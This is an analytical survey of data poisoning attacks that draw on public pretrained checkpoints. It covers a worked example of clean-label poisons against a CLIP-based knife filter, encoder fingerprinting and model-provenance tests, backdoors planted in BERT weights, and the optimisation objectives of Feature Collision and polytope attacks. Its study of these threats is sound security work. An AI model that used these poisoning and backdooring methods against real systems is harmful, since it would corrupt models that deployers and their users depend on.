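# Public pretrained checkpoints as a source of attacker knowledge for data poisoning

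## What does a poisoner need to know, and what does a public checkpoint reveal?

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker changes some of a machine-learning system's training examples, or adds new ones, so that the model trained on them misbehaves in a way the attacker chose. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu et al., 2025) sorts these attacks by goal. Indiscriminate poisoning lowers a model's overall accuracy. Targeted poisoning changes the prediction on one chosen input but not on others. A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when an input contains a chosen trigger, such as a small patch in an image or an odd word in a sentence. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum et al., 2020) cites a survey of 28 organisations that feared poisoning more than other attacks on machine learning.

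Many developers now start from a downloaded checkpoint instead of training a model from scratch. A checkpoint is a saved set of a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and the developer trains it further on a smaller dataset of their own. The original training, usually on a very large general dataset, is called pretraining, and the further training is called fine-tuning. If the checkpoint is public, an attacker can also download it and study most of the future system before the developer builds it.

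Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) made this argument early and briefly in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*. Their attacker knows nothing about the victim's training data but has the model's exact parameters. They thought it reasonable to assume access to the parameters because developers often reuse the same few well-known public networks.

### A classifier on top of CLIP

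Suppose a firm runs a second-hand marketplace and wants software to flag photos of knives, which its rules forbid. It cannot afford to train a vision model, so it downloads CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes training CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. One half of the model turns an image into a list of numbers, called features, and the other half does the same for a text. Training moves each image's features towards those of its own text and away from those of the other texts in the batch. The image half, an encoder, works for many tasks nobody had in mind when OpenAI trained it.

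The firm gathers a few thousand photos from the web, pays people to label them "knife" or "permitted", and trains one small output layer on the features that an encoder φ computes from them. *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning* (2022) describes the usual method. The developer runs every image through φ once, saves the features and labels, and then looks for a matrix W such that Wᵀφ(x) gives the right label for image x. The encoder is called frozen because training does not change φ.

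Suppose a seller wants one particular photo of a knife to pass. The seller could leave a doctored photo of a spoon online and wait for a scraper to collect it, as Shafahi and colleagues suggest for such attacks. The firm's labellers correctly mark the spoon "permitted", which makes the image a clean-label poison. But the seller has adjusted its pixels so that the encoder gives it nearly the same features as the knife photo. An output layer that learns to classify the spoon as "permitted" is then likely to do the same for the knife. The seller needs φ to make this adjustment and can download it for free.

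The firm could instead use full fine-tuning, which updates all the weights, including the encoder's. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, lies in between. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, keep each pretrained weight matrix W₀ fixed and add a product of two thin matrices, so the layer computes with W₀ + BA. If W₀ is d by k, B is d by r and A is r by k, with r often as small as four. Training changes only A and B. B starts at zero, so at the first step the model is exactly the public one. On the language model GPT-3, this cut the file that the developer must save for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. GPT-3's weights were never public, but for a public model of that size the attacker would lack only those 35 megabytes.

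### Levels of knowledge

Security researchers classify attackers by what they know about the victim, meaning the model trained on the poisoned data or the party that trains it. A white-box attacker knows the victim's exact weights. A grey-box attacker knows part of the system, such as its architecture (the arrangement of its layers). A black-box attacker knows neither the weights nor the architecture, and has to craft poisons on a surrogate, the attacker's own substitute for the victim model.

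Papers define "white-box" and "grey-box" differently, so an attacker who counts as white-box in one paper may count as grey-box in another. Zhao and colleagues reserve "white-box" for an attacker who has the training dataset as well as the architecture and parameters. One of their grey-box examples is an attacker who has the pretrained model but not the fine-tuning data, which is the seller's position. Schwarzschild and colleagues use "white-box" for almost the same situation, in which the attacker has the frozen encoder and the victim trains its own output layer.

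An attacker crafts the poison before the victim's training begins, when the final weights do not yet exist. Even an employee with access to every file could only predict them, by running the firm's training with the same data and settings. "Insider knowledge" should therefore mean the ability to simulate the victim's training accurately, and the public checkpoint provides the starting point for that simulation.

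An attack's success rate is the share of trials in which the victim model shows the behaviour the attacker wanted. The black-box gap is the difference between that rate when the attacker has the victim's exact pretrained weights and when the attacker doesn't. In one benchmark by Schwarzschild and colleagues, the strongest attack fell from 85% with the weights to 8.5% without them. According to *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019), earlier demonstrations of clean-label poisoning had all assumed complete knowledge of the victim model.

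### What the attacker can download, and what stays hidden

A public checkpoint generally reveals the model's architecture and starting weights. It also comes with the preprocessing, because the model works badly without it. Images are resized and cropped, while text is split by a tokenizer into the pieces the model takes as input. CLIP's tokenizer, for example, lower-cases the text and uses a vocabulary of 49,152 pieces. An attacker who knows the preprocessing can check whether a poisoned example will still have its intended effect on the model's features.

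Pretraining data is only sometimes public. Radford and colleagues released CLIP's code and weights and described how they built its dataset, by searching for 500,000 queries and keeping at most 20,000 image-text pairs for each. That is enough detail to build a similar dataset, but not to reproduce the original. The name "CLIP" also doesn't fully identify the weights, since the paper describes eight models, five from one architecture family and three from another.

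The firm keeps its fine-tuning data, new output layer, training settings and random seed private. The seed is the number that fixes the order of examples and other chance events in training. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, count knowledge of the victim's defences separately.

If the victim keeps the encoder frozen, some of what the checkpoint doesn't reveal looks easy to guess. The attacker can scrape similar photos and train similar output layers, which takes little computing once the features are on disk. *Reproducible scaling laws* tried three learning rates and three training lengths for each model and dataset, and kept the best. An attacker who guessed that the victim did the same would have nine combinations to try. Not knowing the random seed may also hinder the attacker less than one would expect. *Model Stock* (2024)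 fine-tuned one pretrained model on the image collection ImageNet with various seeds, and the resulting models were all almost the same distance from the starting point and at almost the same angle to one another. An attacker who runs a few seeds can therefore learn how far the victim's model will probably move, but not the exact direction.

Training settings can still matter a great deal. Schwarzschild and colleagues reproduced the attack by Shafahi and colleagues with a 92% success rate, which fell to 51% when training included ordinary random flips and crops of the images. An attacker can't learn from a checkpoint whether the firm will use these augmentations.

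### A known start plus an unknown change

The position is easier to see in symbols. Write θ₀ for the public weights, θ for the weights after fine-tuning, and Δ for the change:

θ = θ₀ + Δ

The attacker has the pretrained weights θ₀ but not Δ, the change that fine-tuning makes to them. The attacker also doesn't know the weights of the new output layer, which Δ doesn't include. If the encoder is frozen, Δ is zero and the attacker has an exact copy of the encoder. With LoRA, Δ is the low-rank product BA in the matrices that the developer chose to adapt. With full fine-tuning, Δ can be any change to the weights. Describing a public checkpoint as "near white-box" knowledge therefore implies both that Δ is small and that it has little effect on the attack.

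Researchers have measured how far fine-tuning moves a model's weights, usually as the relative change ‖Δ‖ / ‖θ₀‖, where θ₀ is the starting weights, Δ is the change, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. *How fine can fine-tuning be?* (2020) found that fine-tuned language models stay very close to their starting weights, and that the distance grows with the number of training steps. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) measured Qwen2.5 language models after supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) and after reinforcement learning (training on rewards). *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* (2026) compared the base and instruction-following versions of several open model families. In *Reuse or Relearn?* (2026), Turkoglu, Marsocci and colleagues fully fine-tuned encoders for satellite images. These papers average over layers in different ways,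 so only the rough sizes of the changes can be compared.

| Model and further training | Relative weight change | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, reinforcement learning | 0.001 | *Sparse but Critical* |
| Qwen2.5-32B, supervised fine-tuning | 0.003 | *Sparse but Critical* |
| Mistral v0.3, base to instruct | 0.006 | *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base to instruct | 0.045 | *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* |
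| Llama-3.2-1B, base to instruct | 0.156 | *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* |
| Five satellite-image encoders, mean over three tasks | 0.46–0.49 | Turkoglu and colleagues |
| CROMA (one such encoder), crop classification over time | 1.33–1.45 | Turkoglu and colleagues |

The values vary by a factor of about a thousand. In the last row, the change is larger than the starting weights, so it would be odd to call an attacker who holds only θ₀ nearly white-box. CLIP's weights change much less when the new task is ordinary, and Turkoglu and colleagues found that the model then kept its main pretrained structure almost intact. Δ would therefore probably be small for the marketplace firm, even under full fine-tuning, but it might be larger for a firm that sorted satellite images.

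Knowing the weights is also far more useful to a poisoner than knowing the architecture. *ZipLLM* (2025) subtracted the weights of Llama-3.1-8B from those of three models fine-tuned from it, and the differences clustered tightly around zero. The differences were much larger and less structured for models from the Mistral-7B-v0.3 family, which have almost the same architecture but were pretrained separately.

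Size is only half of the claim, though, and the easier half to measure. For a small change, the features of an image x after fine-tuning are roughly

f(x; θ₀ + Δ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + J(x)Δ

where J(x) records how strongly each feature of x responds to each weight. A large Δ can leave the features alone if it lies where J(x) is close to zero, and a small one can shift them a lot. Hu and colleagues give a striking case. In one matrix of GPT-3 the LoRA change had a norm of 6.91 against 61.95 for the original weights, about 11%. But along the directions in which the change acted, the original matrix had a norm of only 0.32, so fine-tuning had amplified those directions more than twentyfold. Turkoglu and colleagues add that random changes of the same size disturb a model's main directions far less than fine-tuning does. Fine-tuning evidently puts its changes where they count.

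A change in the weights that matters for the developer's task may not matter for the poison. The seller needs the spoon p and the knife t to have similar features after training. To first order, fine-tuning changes the difference between their features by (J(p) − J(t))Δ, so a change that shifts both images' features equally does not hurt the seller. We can't tell whether that happens from a table of weight changes, only from experiments in which someone crafts poisons on θ₀ and a victim then trains on them.

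### Reading a checkpoint and tampering with it

In everything above, the checkpoint is clean and the attacker only reads it. A separate body of work covers attacks in which the attacker alters the checkpoint and gets the victim to download it. The two threats are easy to confuse because both arise from shared pretrained models.

*Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (Kurita, Michel and Neubig, 2020) gives the standard example. The attacker publishes modified weights of BERT, a widely used language model, perhaps on a site made to look like a mirror of the official one. The victim fine-tunes them on clean data. The resulting model performs normally, except that a rare string such as "cf" in a sentence flips its classification, say from negative to positive.

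The difficulty for this attacker is that the victim's fine-tuning may overwrite the backdoor. Kurita and colleagues dealt with that in two ways. When they trained the backdoor into the weights, they added a penalty wherever a step that improves the victim's task would weaken the backdoor:

L_P(θ) + λ max(0, −∇L_P(θ)ᵀ∇L_FT(θ))

Here L_P measures how badly the backdoor works, L_FT is the victim's own training loss, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The attack also replaced the internal representation of each trigger word with the average representation of ten words that suggest the desired class. Because the triggers are rare, fine-tuning hardly changes their representations.

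On film reviews, the trigger then flipped 100% of the negative sentences, even when the attacker had only reviews from other websites to practise on. Spam detection was harder to attack, with 58% flipped when the attacker had the victim's own dataset. Kurita and colleagues included that full-knowledge setting citing Kerckhoffs's principle that a defence should not rest on secrecy. The backdoor was also sensitive to the victim's settings. Raising the learning rate from 2e-5 to 5e-5 cut the flip rate on film reviews from 100% to 65% and lowered ordinary accuracy by about two points.

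*Poison-then-Hide* (2026) describes an attack that plants a backdoor in a vision encoder. The backdoor stays dormant in the published weights and becomes active once the victim fine-tunes them. Before publishing the weights, the attacker simulates this fine-tuning on data similar to the victim's.

These results are weak evidence about the seller's chances. Kurita and colleagues could shape θ₀ so that their backdoor would survive Δ, while an attacker who can only read θ₀ must instead work through examples added to the training set. Kurita and colleagues recommend checksums, short codes that show whether a file matches the official release. They would expose a forged copy of CLIP but not this attack, because the seller studies the genuine release and the firm uses an unaltered copy of it.

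Public checkpoints can help attackers who don't poison training data. *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (2026) also assumes an attacker who downloads public encoders without knowing what victims will use them for, but this attacker alters the inputs to a finished system.

### The argument in four premises

The argument that public checkpoints give poisoners near white-box knowledge depends on four empirical claims, any of which could be false even if the others are true.

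1. Many victims start from few checkpoints. If they do, study of one model pays off against a large number of systems. Usage figures would refute this if they showed developers spread thinly over many separately pretrained models, or mostly building on private ones.

2. An attacker can learn or guess which checkpoint a victim uses. A firm may announce it, or it may be the obvious choice. Against this premise would count tests in which people with realistic access to deployed systems did no better than chance at naming the base, provided that hedging across several candidates did not work either.

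3. Known weights make poisons stronger. The test is the black-box gap, with the same number of poisons and the same victim on both sides. A gap near zero would refute the premise, though victims should take no comfort if both success rates were high: poisons would then work without the checkpoint, and its being public would simply not matter.

4. Fine-tuning does not undo the advantage. For a frozen encoder this is nearly automatic, since Δ is zero. For LoRA and full fine-tuning it is an open question each time. The premise fails wherever poisons crafted on the true starting weights do no better, once the victim has finished training, than poisons crafted on some unrelated model.

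## How many models start from the same few checkpoints, and can an attacker tell which one?

Most evidence on how often developers share checkpoints comes from Hugging Face, the largest public repository of machine-learning models. A developer who uploads a fine-tuned model there can tag it with its parent, the model it started from. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) used these tags to build family trees from the metadata of all 1.86 million models on the site. It found 191,072 links between a fine-tuned model and its parent, and 119.8 million pairs of siblings, meaning two models fine-tuned from the same parent.

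A parent with n fine-tuned children contributes n(n − 1)/2 sibling pairs, so the average fine-tuned model has about 1,250 siblings (2 × 119.8 million / 191,072). A few enormous families pull this average up. Those families are attractive to a poisoner because work on one parent could help attack thousands of models.

An attacker who knew nothing about the victim would be unlikely to guess its parent checkpoint. Two fine-tuned models picked at random share a parent only about once in 150 tries, as often as they would if developers chose evenly among 150 checkpoints. Laufer and colleagues also counted 193 billion trios of siblings. A parent with n children contributes n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 trios, so no parent can have more than about 10,500 children, or 5.5% of the links. An attacker who always guessed the most popular parent would therefore be right at most one time in eighteen. Most attackers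 would know more about the victim. Someone who wants to corrupt a photo classifier can ignore the language models, for instance, though the counts don't show how many checkpoints this rules out.

In 40,922 cases, about a fifth of the links in the family trees, the parent is itself a fine-tuned version of an earlier model. The victim's starting weights θ₀ are then the parent's, so an attacker who downloads the well-known model at the root of the tree has only an approximation of θ₀.

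### Downloads

Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, studied downloads instead of model lineage. They used Hugging Face's internal logs from June 2020 to August 2025, counting at most one download per user per day, and listed the 200 most downloaded models each week. Only 2,875 of the roughly 1.88 million models on the site ever appeared on these lists, and those models accounted for 49.6% of all downloads.

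However, no single model dominates. The table gives the shares of some well-known encoders and language models. In the second group of rows, the shares are of downloads of only those models created between August 2024 and August 2025.

| Model | Type | Share of downloads |
|---|---|---|
| *All years, 2020–2025* | | |
| BERT (base, uncased) | text encoder | 2.9% |
| CLIP (ViT-L/14) | image-text encoder | 2.1% |
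| DistilBERT (base, uncased) | text encoder | 1.1% |
| *Created August 2024–August 2025* | | |
| DeepSeek-R1 | language model | 2.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | language model | 1.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, compressed copy | language model | 1.0% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, compressed copy | language model | 0.9% |
| CLIP (ViT-B/32), converted copy | image-text encoder | 0.8% |

These shares probably understate how much people rely on the older encoders. Longpre and colleagues counted only downloads made within a year of a model's creation, because automated software keeps fetching old models that nobody then uses. The serving program vLLM, for example, downloads a small model called OPT-125M whenever its developers run their tests. But the rule also excludes downloads by firms that choose a four-year-old CLIP today because it is cheap and works well. Repackaging also hides reliance on older models,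 because it splits downloads of one checkpoint across several names. The last row, for example, is a 2021 model that someone converted to another file format and uploaded again. Three organisations that specialise in such repackaging accounted for over 22% of recent downloads.

Concentration has also changed over time. Before late 2022, models from Google, Meta and OpenAI made up 40–60% of downloads. Downloads then became less concentrated as hobbyists and online communities began to adapt image generators, but in 2025 they started to concentrate again around the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen. The first premise of the argument, that many victims start from few checkpoints, seems broadly right for public repositories if "few" means one or two hundred, but wrong if it means five.

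### From repositories to products

None of this measures deployed systems, which are what a poisoner would usually want to corrupt. A download may end up in an abandoned student project or on servers that millions of people use. Longpre and colleagues describe downloads as at best a proxy for use. Their filters, which drop models with fewer than 200 downloads, excluded more than half of the models on the site, so a count of fine-tuned models includes many that hardly anyone runs.

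Repository counts also miss products whose makers keep the fine-tuned weights private. Cursor, which makes a code editor, offers a programming model called Composer 2. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the company compared possible base models on its own codebase, coding knowledge, state tracking and how well they ran. It chose Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model with 1.04 trillion parameters from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Cursor then continued pretraining on mostly code and finished with reinforcement learning that updated all the weights. Willison (2026) quotes Moonshot confirming the arrangement and saying that Cursor accessed Kimi through a hosting company, Fireworks AI. Use through a hosting company may not appear in Hugging Face's download figures.

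Composer 2 is a commercial product with a public starting point, but Cursor trained its base much further, whereas the marketplace firm kept its copy of CLIP frozen. A Cursor vice-president said that only about a quarter of the computing behind the final model came from the base, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). Computing effort isn't the same as distance between weights, but the figure suggests that the change Δ is larger here than in light fine-tuning. We can't tell from one case how many other products have an open-weight base. The number may be large, but there is no register from which to count it.

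### When the developer gives the base away

An attacker can often read the name of a model's parent, the checkpoint it was trained from, in the model's Hugging Face tags. About 67% of models have a model card, the page where developers document a model, and almost all models with known relatives have one. Even if the developer named no parent, the attacker can rule out most candidates using the configuration file, which lists details such as the vocabulary size and the number of attention heads.

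A model's licence can also help an attacker identify its base. The licence of Google's Gemma models requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include a copy of the agreement, which largely reveals the base. Many developers ignore such terms, though. Laufer and colleagues found that about 15% of derived models carried a different licence from their parent, and that licences generally shifted from restrictive to permissive. A permissive licence such as Apache-2.0 covers so many models that it hardly narrows the attacker's search.

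A company that runs its model on its own servers doesn't have to publish any of these files. When Cursor launched Composer 2 in March 2026, it did not mention that the model was built on Kimi. Very soon afterwards, according to cozypet's *What Cursor Didn't Say About Composer 2*, a developer debugging a connection to Cursor's servers noticed that the response gave the model's name as "kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast". Cursor confirmed the base shortly after. It named Kimi K2.5 when it announced the next version, Composer 2.5, so identifying the base required no statistical test for either version.

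### Identifying an encoder from its labels

Even if the marketplace firm reveals only whether it accepts a photo, the seller can still try to work out the encoder from these decisions. *Teacher Model Fingerprinting Attacks Against Transfer Learning* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2021) presents a method for an attacker who sees only the victim model's top label, knows nothing about its training data and has a list of candidate encoders.

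The attacker starts with an ordinary photo x and one candidate encoder φ. Beginning from a plain grey image, the attacker adjusts the pixels for 30,000 steps to find a second image x′ whose features match those of the photo:

x′ = argmin over x̃ of ‖φ(x̃) − φ(x)‖

To a person, x′ usually looks like abstract noise. The attacker checks that the candidate's original classifier gives both images the same label, and starts again if it doesn't. After doing all this on their own computer, the attacker sends both images to the victim and notes whether the labels it returns agree.

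The victim's output layer receives only features. If the victim uses the candidate encoder φ, the two images have nearly identical features, so the output layer will usually give them the same label whatever it has learnt. If the victim uses some other encoder, their features are quite different and the labels should match less often. The attacker repeats this with many photos for every candidate and picks the candidate with the largest share of matching labels. If that share is below a threshold, the attacker concludes that the encoder is not on the list. The threshold is either 0.3 or the result of dividing 1.5 by the number of classes, whichever is higher.

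Optimising a fingerprinting image is similar to optimising the seller's doctored spoon, except that the image can look like anything and doesn't have to pass for a spoon.

Chen and colleagues tested this on 126 victim models with frozen encoders, using seven well-known image networks, six classification tasks and three output-layer designs. With 100 pairs of images per candidate, the method identified the right encoder for all 126. Two of the seven candidates were versions of AlexNet from different organisations, so the method can distinguish weights as well as architectures. It was also right every time with 50 pairs per candidate, or 700 queries across the seven candidates. With ten pairs per candidate, it was right for 120 of the 126.

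The method did less well when the victim's encoder was not on the attacker's list. For 18 victims built on one such encoder, GoogLeNet, it correctly returned no answer for 13 and named a wrong encoder for five. It also returned no answer for 31 of 36 victims trained from scratch. An attacker who trusted a wrong name would craft every poison on the wrong model.

A victim's encoder is harder to identify when the victim has only two classes, such as "knife" and "permitted", than when it has many. In a task that separated dogs from cats, image pairs made for the encoder VGG19 matched 66–86% of the time on victims that used its close relative VGG16. In a task with 100 classes, the figure was 4–13%. One reason is that a classifier may give every strange image the same label, so that all the candidates seem to match. Chen and colleagues suggest ignoring matches on the most common label and accepting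 a result only if at least seven other matches remain. With 100 pairs made from ordinary photos, all 126 identifications passed this stricter test. When the attacker started from random noise instead, only 41 passed, though all of those were correct. To pass the test, the seller needs the firm's classifier to label some of the images "knife", and the firm may close the account of a seller who keeps submitting photos it rejects.

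Some victims also change the encoder by discarding its last layers and using the features from earlier ones. When the victims dropped the last block of layers, the method still identified all 126, even though the attacker didn't know where they had cut. When they dropped the last two blocks, accuracy fell to 65.87%. Early layers respond to edges and textures, which all image networks detect in much the same way, while deeper layers differ more between networks.

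Accuracy also tended to fall as victims fine-tuned more blocks. The decline was uneven, partly because Chen and colleagues cut the learning rate a hundredfold for victims that fine-tuned four or five blocks, so those weights moved less. Encoders with batch normalisation, which rescales features using running averages of the data, became especially hard to tell apart after fine-tuning. If fine-tuning has changed the features so much that fingerprint pairs no longer match, identifying the encoder should be less useful to an attacker, because poisons that depend on the same kind of match have probably been spoiled too.

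Closely related encoders are also hard to tell apart. In another experiment, the candidates included clean encoders and backdoored versions fine-tuned from them. The method was right for 19 of 27 victims with a backdoored encoder and 15 of 27 with a clean one.

A firm could make its encoder harder to identify with fairly little loss of accuracy. On one ten-class task, randomly cropping and resizing each incoming image cut the number of correct identifications from 21 of 21 to 13 and lowered ordinary accuracy by about five points. Retraining the encoder to push its features away from the public ones cut the number to seven without lowering accuracy, but the firm then gives up the convenience of a frozen encoder.

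All the encoders in these tests were convolutional image networks, an older design than most versions of CLIP use. The same reasoning applies to any frozen encoder, but an attacker today would have to choose among more candidates, many of them related. The test on backdoored encoders suggests that this would make identification less accurate.

### Tracing a language model to its base

Interest in tracing language models comes mainly from companies that suspect someone has reused their model in breach of its licence. Their tests would work equally well for a poisoner. Some only require sending questions to the suspect model, while others require access to its weights.

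Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, test whether a suspect model was derived from a candidate parent. They send both models the same short random prompts, chosen so that no continuation is obvious, and record how often both produce the same next token (a word or piece of a word). Unrelated models also agree some of the time, so they compare this rate with the suspect's rate of agreement with a set of control models. They declare the candidate to be the parent only if it agrees with the suspect more often than every other model does, by a statistically significant margin.

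They tried this on more than 600 models from Hugging Face, all with four billion parameters or fewer. With 3,000 prompts per model, 90–95% of the parents the test identified were correct, and it found 80–90% of the true parents. Choosing more informative prompts reduced the number needed to 500 without worsening these results. A poisoner needs only the best guess, not statistical significance, so it is more relevant that the true parent had the highest agreement of all candidates for 93% of derived models in one collection and 89% in the other.

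Those tests sent raw text to every model. Commercial chatbots usually wrap the user's message in a template with markers and hidden instructions, which greatly changes the next token. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) compared methods under such conditions on 56 public models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. It reports AUC, the chance that a method scores a related pair of models higher than an unrelated pair. Guessing would give 0.5. The next-token test of Nikolić and colleagues scored 0.988 when every model received raw text but only 0.556 when the chat models got their usual templates.

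Zhang and colleagues avoid the problem by asking multiple-choice questions, since a model can word its answer differently and still pick the same option. From 3,000 exam questions, they keep 40 that the candidate base gets wrong. The base must confidently choose the same wrong answer whatever the order of the options, and an unrelated model must rarely make the same mistake. A suspect model that repeats these unusual errors probably inherited them. When the base was Qwen-2.5-7B, its instruction-following version gave the same answer as the base on 39 of the 40 questions, while the unrelated Qwen3-1.7B did so on 10.

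Across 770 pairs of models, the method reached an AUC of 0.967 and detected 87.8% of related pairs at a 1% false alarm rate. In a second test that varied system prompts, role-play instructions, retrieved documents and sampling settings, its AUC was 0.995. An attacker would have to run it against every plausible base model. With 150 unrelated candidates, a 1% false alarm rate would produce one or two wrong names beside the right one, so the attacker would still have a short list.

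However, a positive result may identify only the family of models, not the exact checkpoint. Zhang and colleagues counted two models as related if they belonged to the same group, and each group held a pretrained model, its instruction-following version and six other descendants. An attacker who wants the exact starting weights still has to work out which of these the victim used. Both methods also assume that the provider isn't trying to hide the base model, and both require the victim's model to answer questions of the attacker's choosing. They don't work on a language model that has been turned into a spam filter and returns only "spam" or "not spam".

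*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang et al., 2025) uses the order of a base model's training data to test whether a suspect model derives from it. Models memorize late examples better than early ones, so if the suspect assigns higher probability to text from late in the base model's training, the two are probably related. In tests on over 40 fine-tuned models from the Pythia and OLMo families, the p-value was at most about 10⁻⁸ in all but six cases. The paper also studies whether an attacker can detect the base from text the suspect produced, without querying the suspect. But the attacker needs the base model's training data in its original order, which most developers of open-weight models don't release. In 2025, only about 39% of Hugging Face downloads were of models with any training data available.

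Identifying the base checkpoint is much easier with access to the victim's weights. Subtracting a candidate base's weights from the victim's, as in *ZipLLM*, is a simple provenance test. Other methods compare internal activations. All of these methods require a copy of the victim's model, which an attacker has if the victim publishes its fine-tuned model but not if it runs a closed service.

### Poisoning before the victim exists

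One objection to all the tests that query the victim is that a poisoner has to plant examples before there is a victim to query. By the time the seller can fingerprint the marketplace's classifier, the firm has already collected its photos.

For a firm's first model, then, the attacker has to predict the base, using popularity and practical limits as guides. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Meet Users*, read 662 discussion threads about 38 models on Hugging Face and found that discussion of fine-tuning centred on the smaller ones. Users often complained about access, especially to Meta's Llama models, which they must apply to download. The median downloaded model in 2025 was also small, at 406 million parameters, although a few very large models raised the mean to about 20 billion. An attacker might reasonably bet on a small model that anyone can download without permission.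 The threads are weak evidence, however, because people post about what gives them trouble, and a developer who uses BERT without problems may never post.

An attacker's prediction of which checkpoint victims will use can also go out of date, because a poisoned image may sit on a website for years before anyone scrapes it. Text encoders such as BERT made up about 77% of downloads before late 2022 and about 33% in 2025, so someone who planted poisons for the most popular checkpoint of 2021 would by now have missed many of the victims. The attacker could instead craft poisons that work on several candidate checkpoints at once, and the expected success would depend on how unevenly victims are spread across them.

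The objection is weaker against a system whose owner retrains it. The marketplace firm will probably update its classifier every few months as new kinds of listing appear, so the seller can fingerprint the current version and plant poisons for the next one. This works if the firm keeps the same encoder. It has good reasons to do so, because its software already works with that encoder and it has saved the features of its old photos.

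An attacker who learnt in March 2026 that Cursor's Composer 2 started from Kimi K2.5 could have correctly guessed that the next version, Composer 2.5, would start from the same checkpoint. But when Cursor announced Composer 2.5, it also said that it was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute. The same guess would be wrong for that model, because it would not start from any public checkpoint.

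## How are poisons built against a known frozen encoder, and how much do the exact weights matter?

Suppose the seller has correctly identified the marketplace firm's frozen encoder φ, and so can compute the exact features the output layer will receive for any image. The seller has a photo of a knife, the target t, and some ordinary photos of spoons, the base images b₁, …, b_k. The seller wants to change the pixels of the spoon photos slightly, so that an output layer trained on them labels t "permitted".

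### Colliding with the target or surrounding it

Feature Collision, the attack by Shafahi and colleagues, gives a poison nearly the same features as the target:

p = argmin over x of ‖φ(x) − φ(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

The first term is small when the features of x match the target's, the second is small when x still looks like the spoon, and β sets the balance between them. Starting from b, the attacker alternates between changing the pixels to bring the features closer to the target's and pulling the image part of the way back to b. The attacker can instead drop the second term and cap the change to each pixel at ε.

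Shafahi and colleagues tested this on InceptionV3, a public image network, with an output layer that classified images as dog or fish. Each attack added one poison to 1,800 clean training images, and all 1,099 attacks succeeded, each on a different target. The median confidence in the wrong label was 99.6%, while accuracy on other images fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points. The attack worked equally well when each pixel could change by at most 2 of its 255 brightness levels.

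The paper warns that 100% success is not generally possible. In its experiment, the output layer had 2,048 weights and only 1,801 training examples, so it could fit every example, including the poison. Fitting the poison rotated the decision boundary by 23 degrees on average, enough to put the target on the poison's side. With more training examples than weights, the output layer may fail to fit some poisons, and those would do little for the attacker.

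Convex Polytope, the attack in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, surrounds the target with several poisons instead of placing one on top of it. The attacker chooses poisons p_j and weights c_j to minimise

‖φ(t) − Σ_j c_j φ(p_j)‖² / ‖φ(t)‖²

The weights can't be negative and must add up to one, and no pixel may change by more than ε. Dividing by ‖φ(t)‖² stops encoders with large features from dominating when an attacker crafts poisons on several encoders at once, but it makes no difference with only one.

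All such weighted averages of a set of points make up its convex hull. In two dimensions, this is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. The loss is therefore zero whenever the target's features lie in the convex hull of the poisons' features, even if each poison's features are some distance from the target's. This looser condition also makes the poisons harder to spot. In one example, Feature Collision left the visible outline of a target fish in photos of hooks, but Convex Polytope did not.

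Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues (2020), in *Bullseye Polytope*, pointed out a weakness. Once the target is just inside the hull, the loss is zero and the optimiser has no reason to move it any further from the edge. Their attack, Bullseye Polytope, sets every weight to 1/k:

minimise ‖φ(t) − (1/k) Σ_j φ(p_j)‖²

This is zero only if the target sits at the mean of the poisons. Aghakhani and colleagues also tried nine sets of uneven fixed weights, and the attack generally succeeded more often when the weights were more even. The benefit therefore comes from centring the target, not merely from fixing the weights in advance. Bullseye Polytope is also faster because it doesn't search for weights. Crafting five poisons on 18 surrogates took 47 minutes instead of 1,002.

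All these attacks aim at one exact photo. When Schwarzschild and colleagues mirrored the target image after crafting the poisons, Feature Collision's success fell from 92% to 7% and Convex Polytope's from 88% to 40%. This matters less for the seller, who controls the knife photo being uploaded. An attacker who can't control the photo can replace φ(t) with the average features of several views of the object. In Aghakhani and colleagues' tests on photos of rotating cars, using five views instead of one raised success on unseen angles by about 16 percentage points, to just under 50%.

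### Why the target gets the poisons' label

A short proof explains why surrounding the target works. Write z_j = φ(p_j) for the poisons' features and z = φ(t) for the target's. A linear output layer gives each class i a score w_i·z + a_i, where w_i is a list of weights and a_i is a constant, and it picks the class with the highest score. Let m be the class "permitted". Its lead over another class i is

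d_i(z) = (w_m − w_i)·z + (a_m − a_i)

The layer labels z as m when all these leads are positive. Suppose it does so for every poison, and that the target lies in their convex hull, so that z = Σ_j c_j z_j. Then

d_i(z) = Σ_j c_j d_i(z_j) > 0

The constant stays the same because the weights c_j add up to one. The sum is positive because every d_i(z_j) is positive, no c_j is negative, and at least one c_j is positive. This holds for every class i other than m, so the target also gets the label m.

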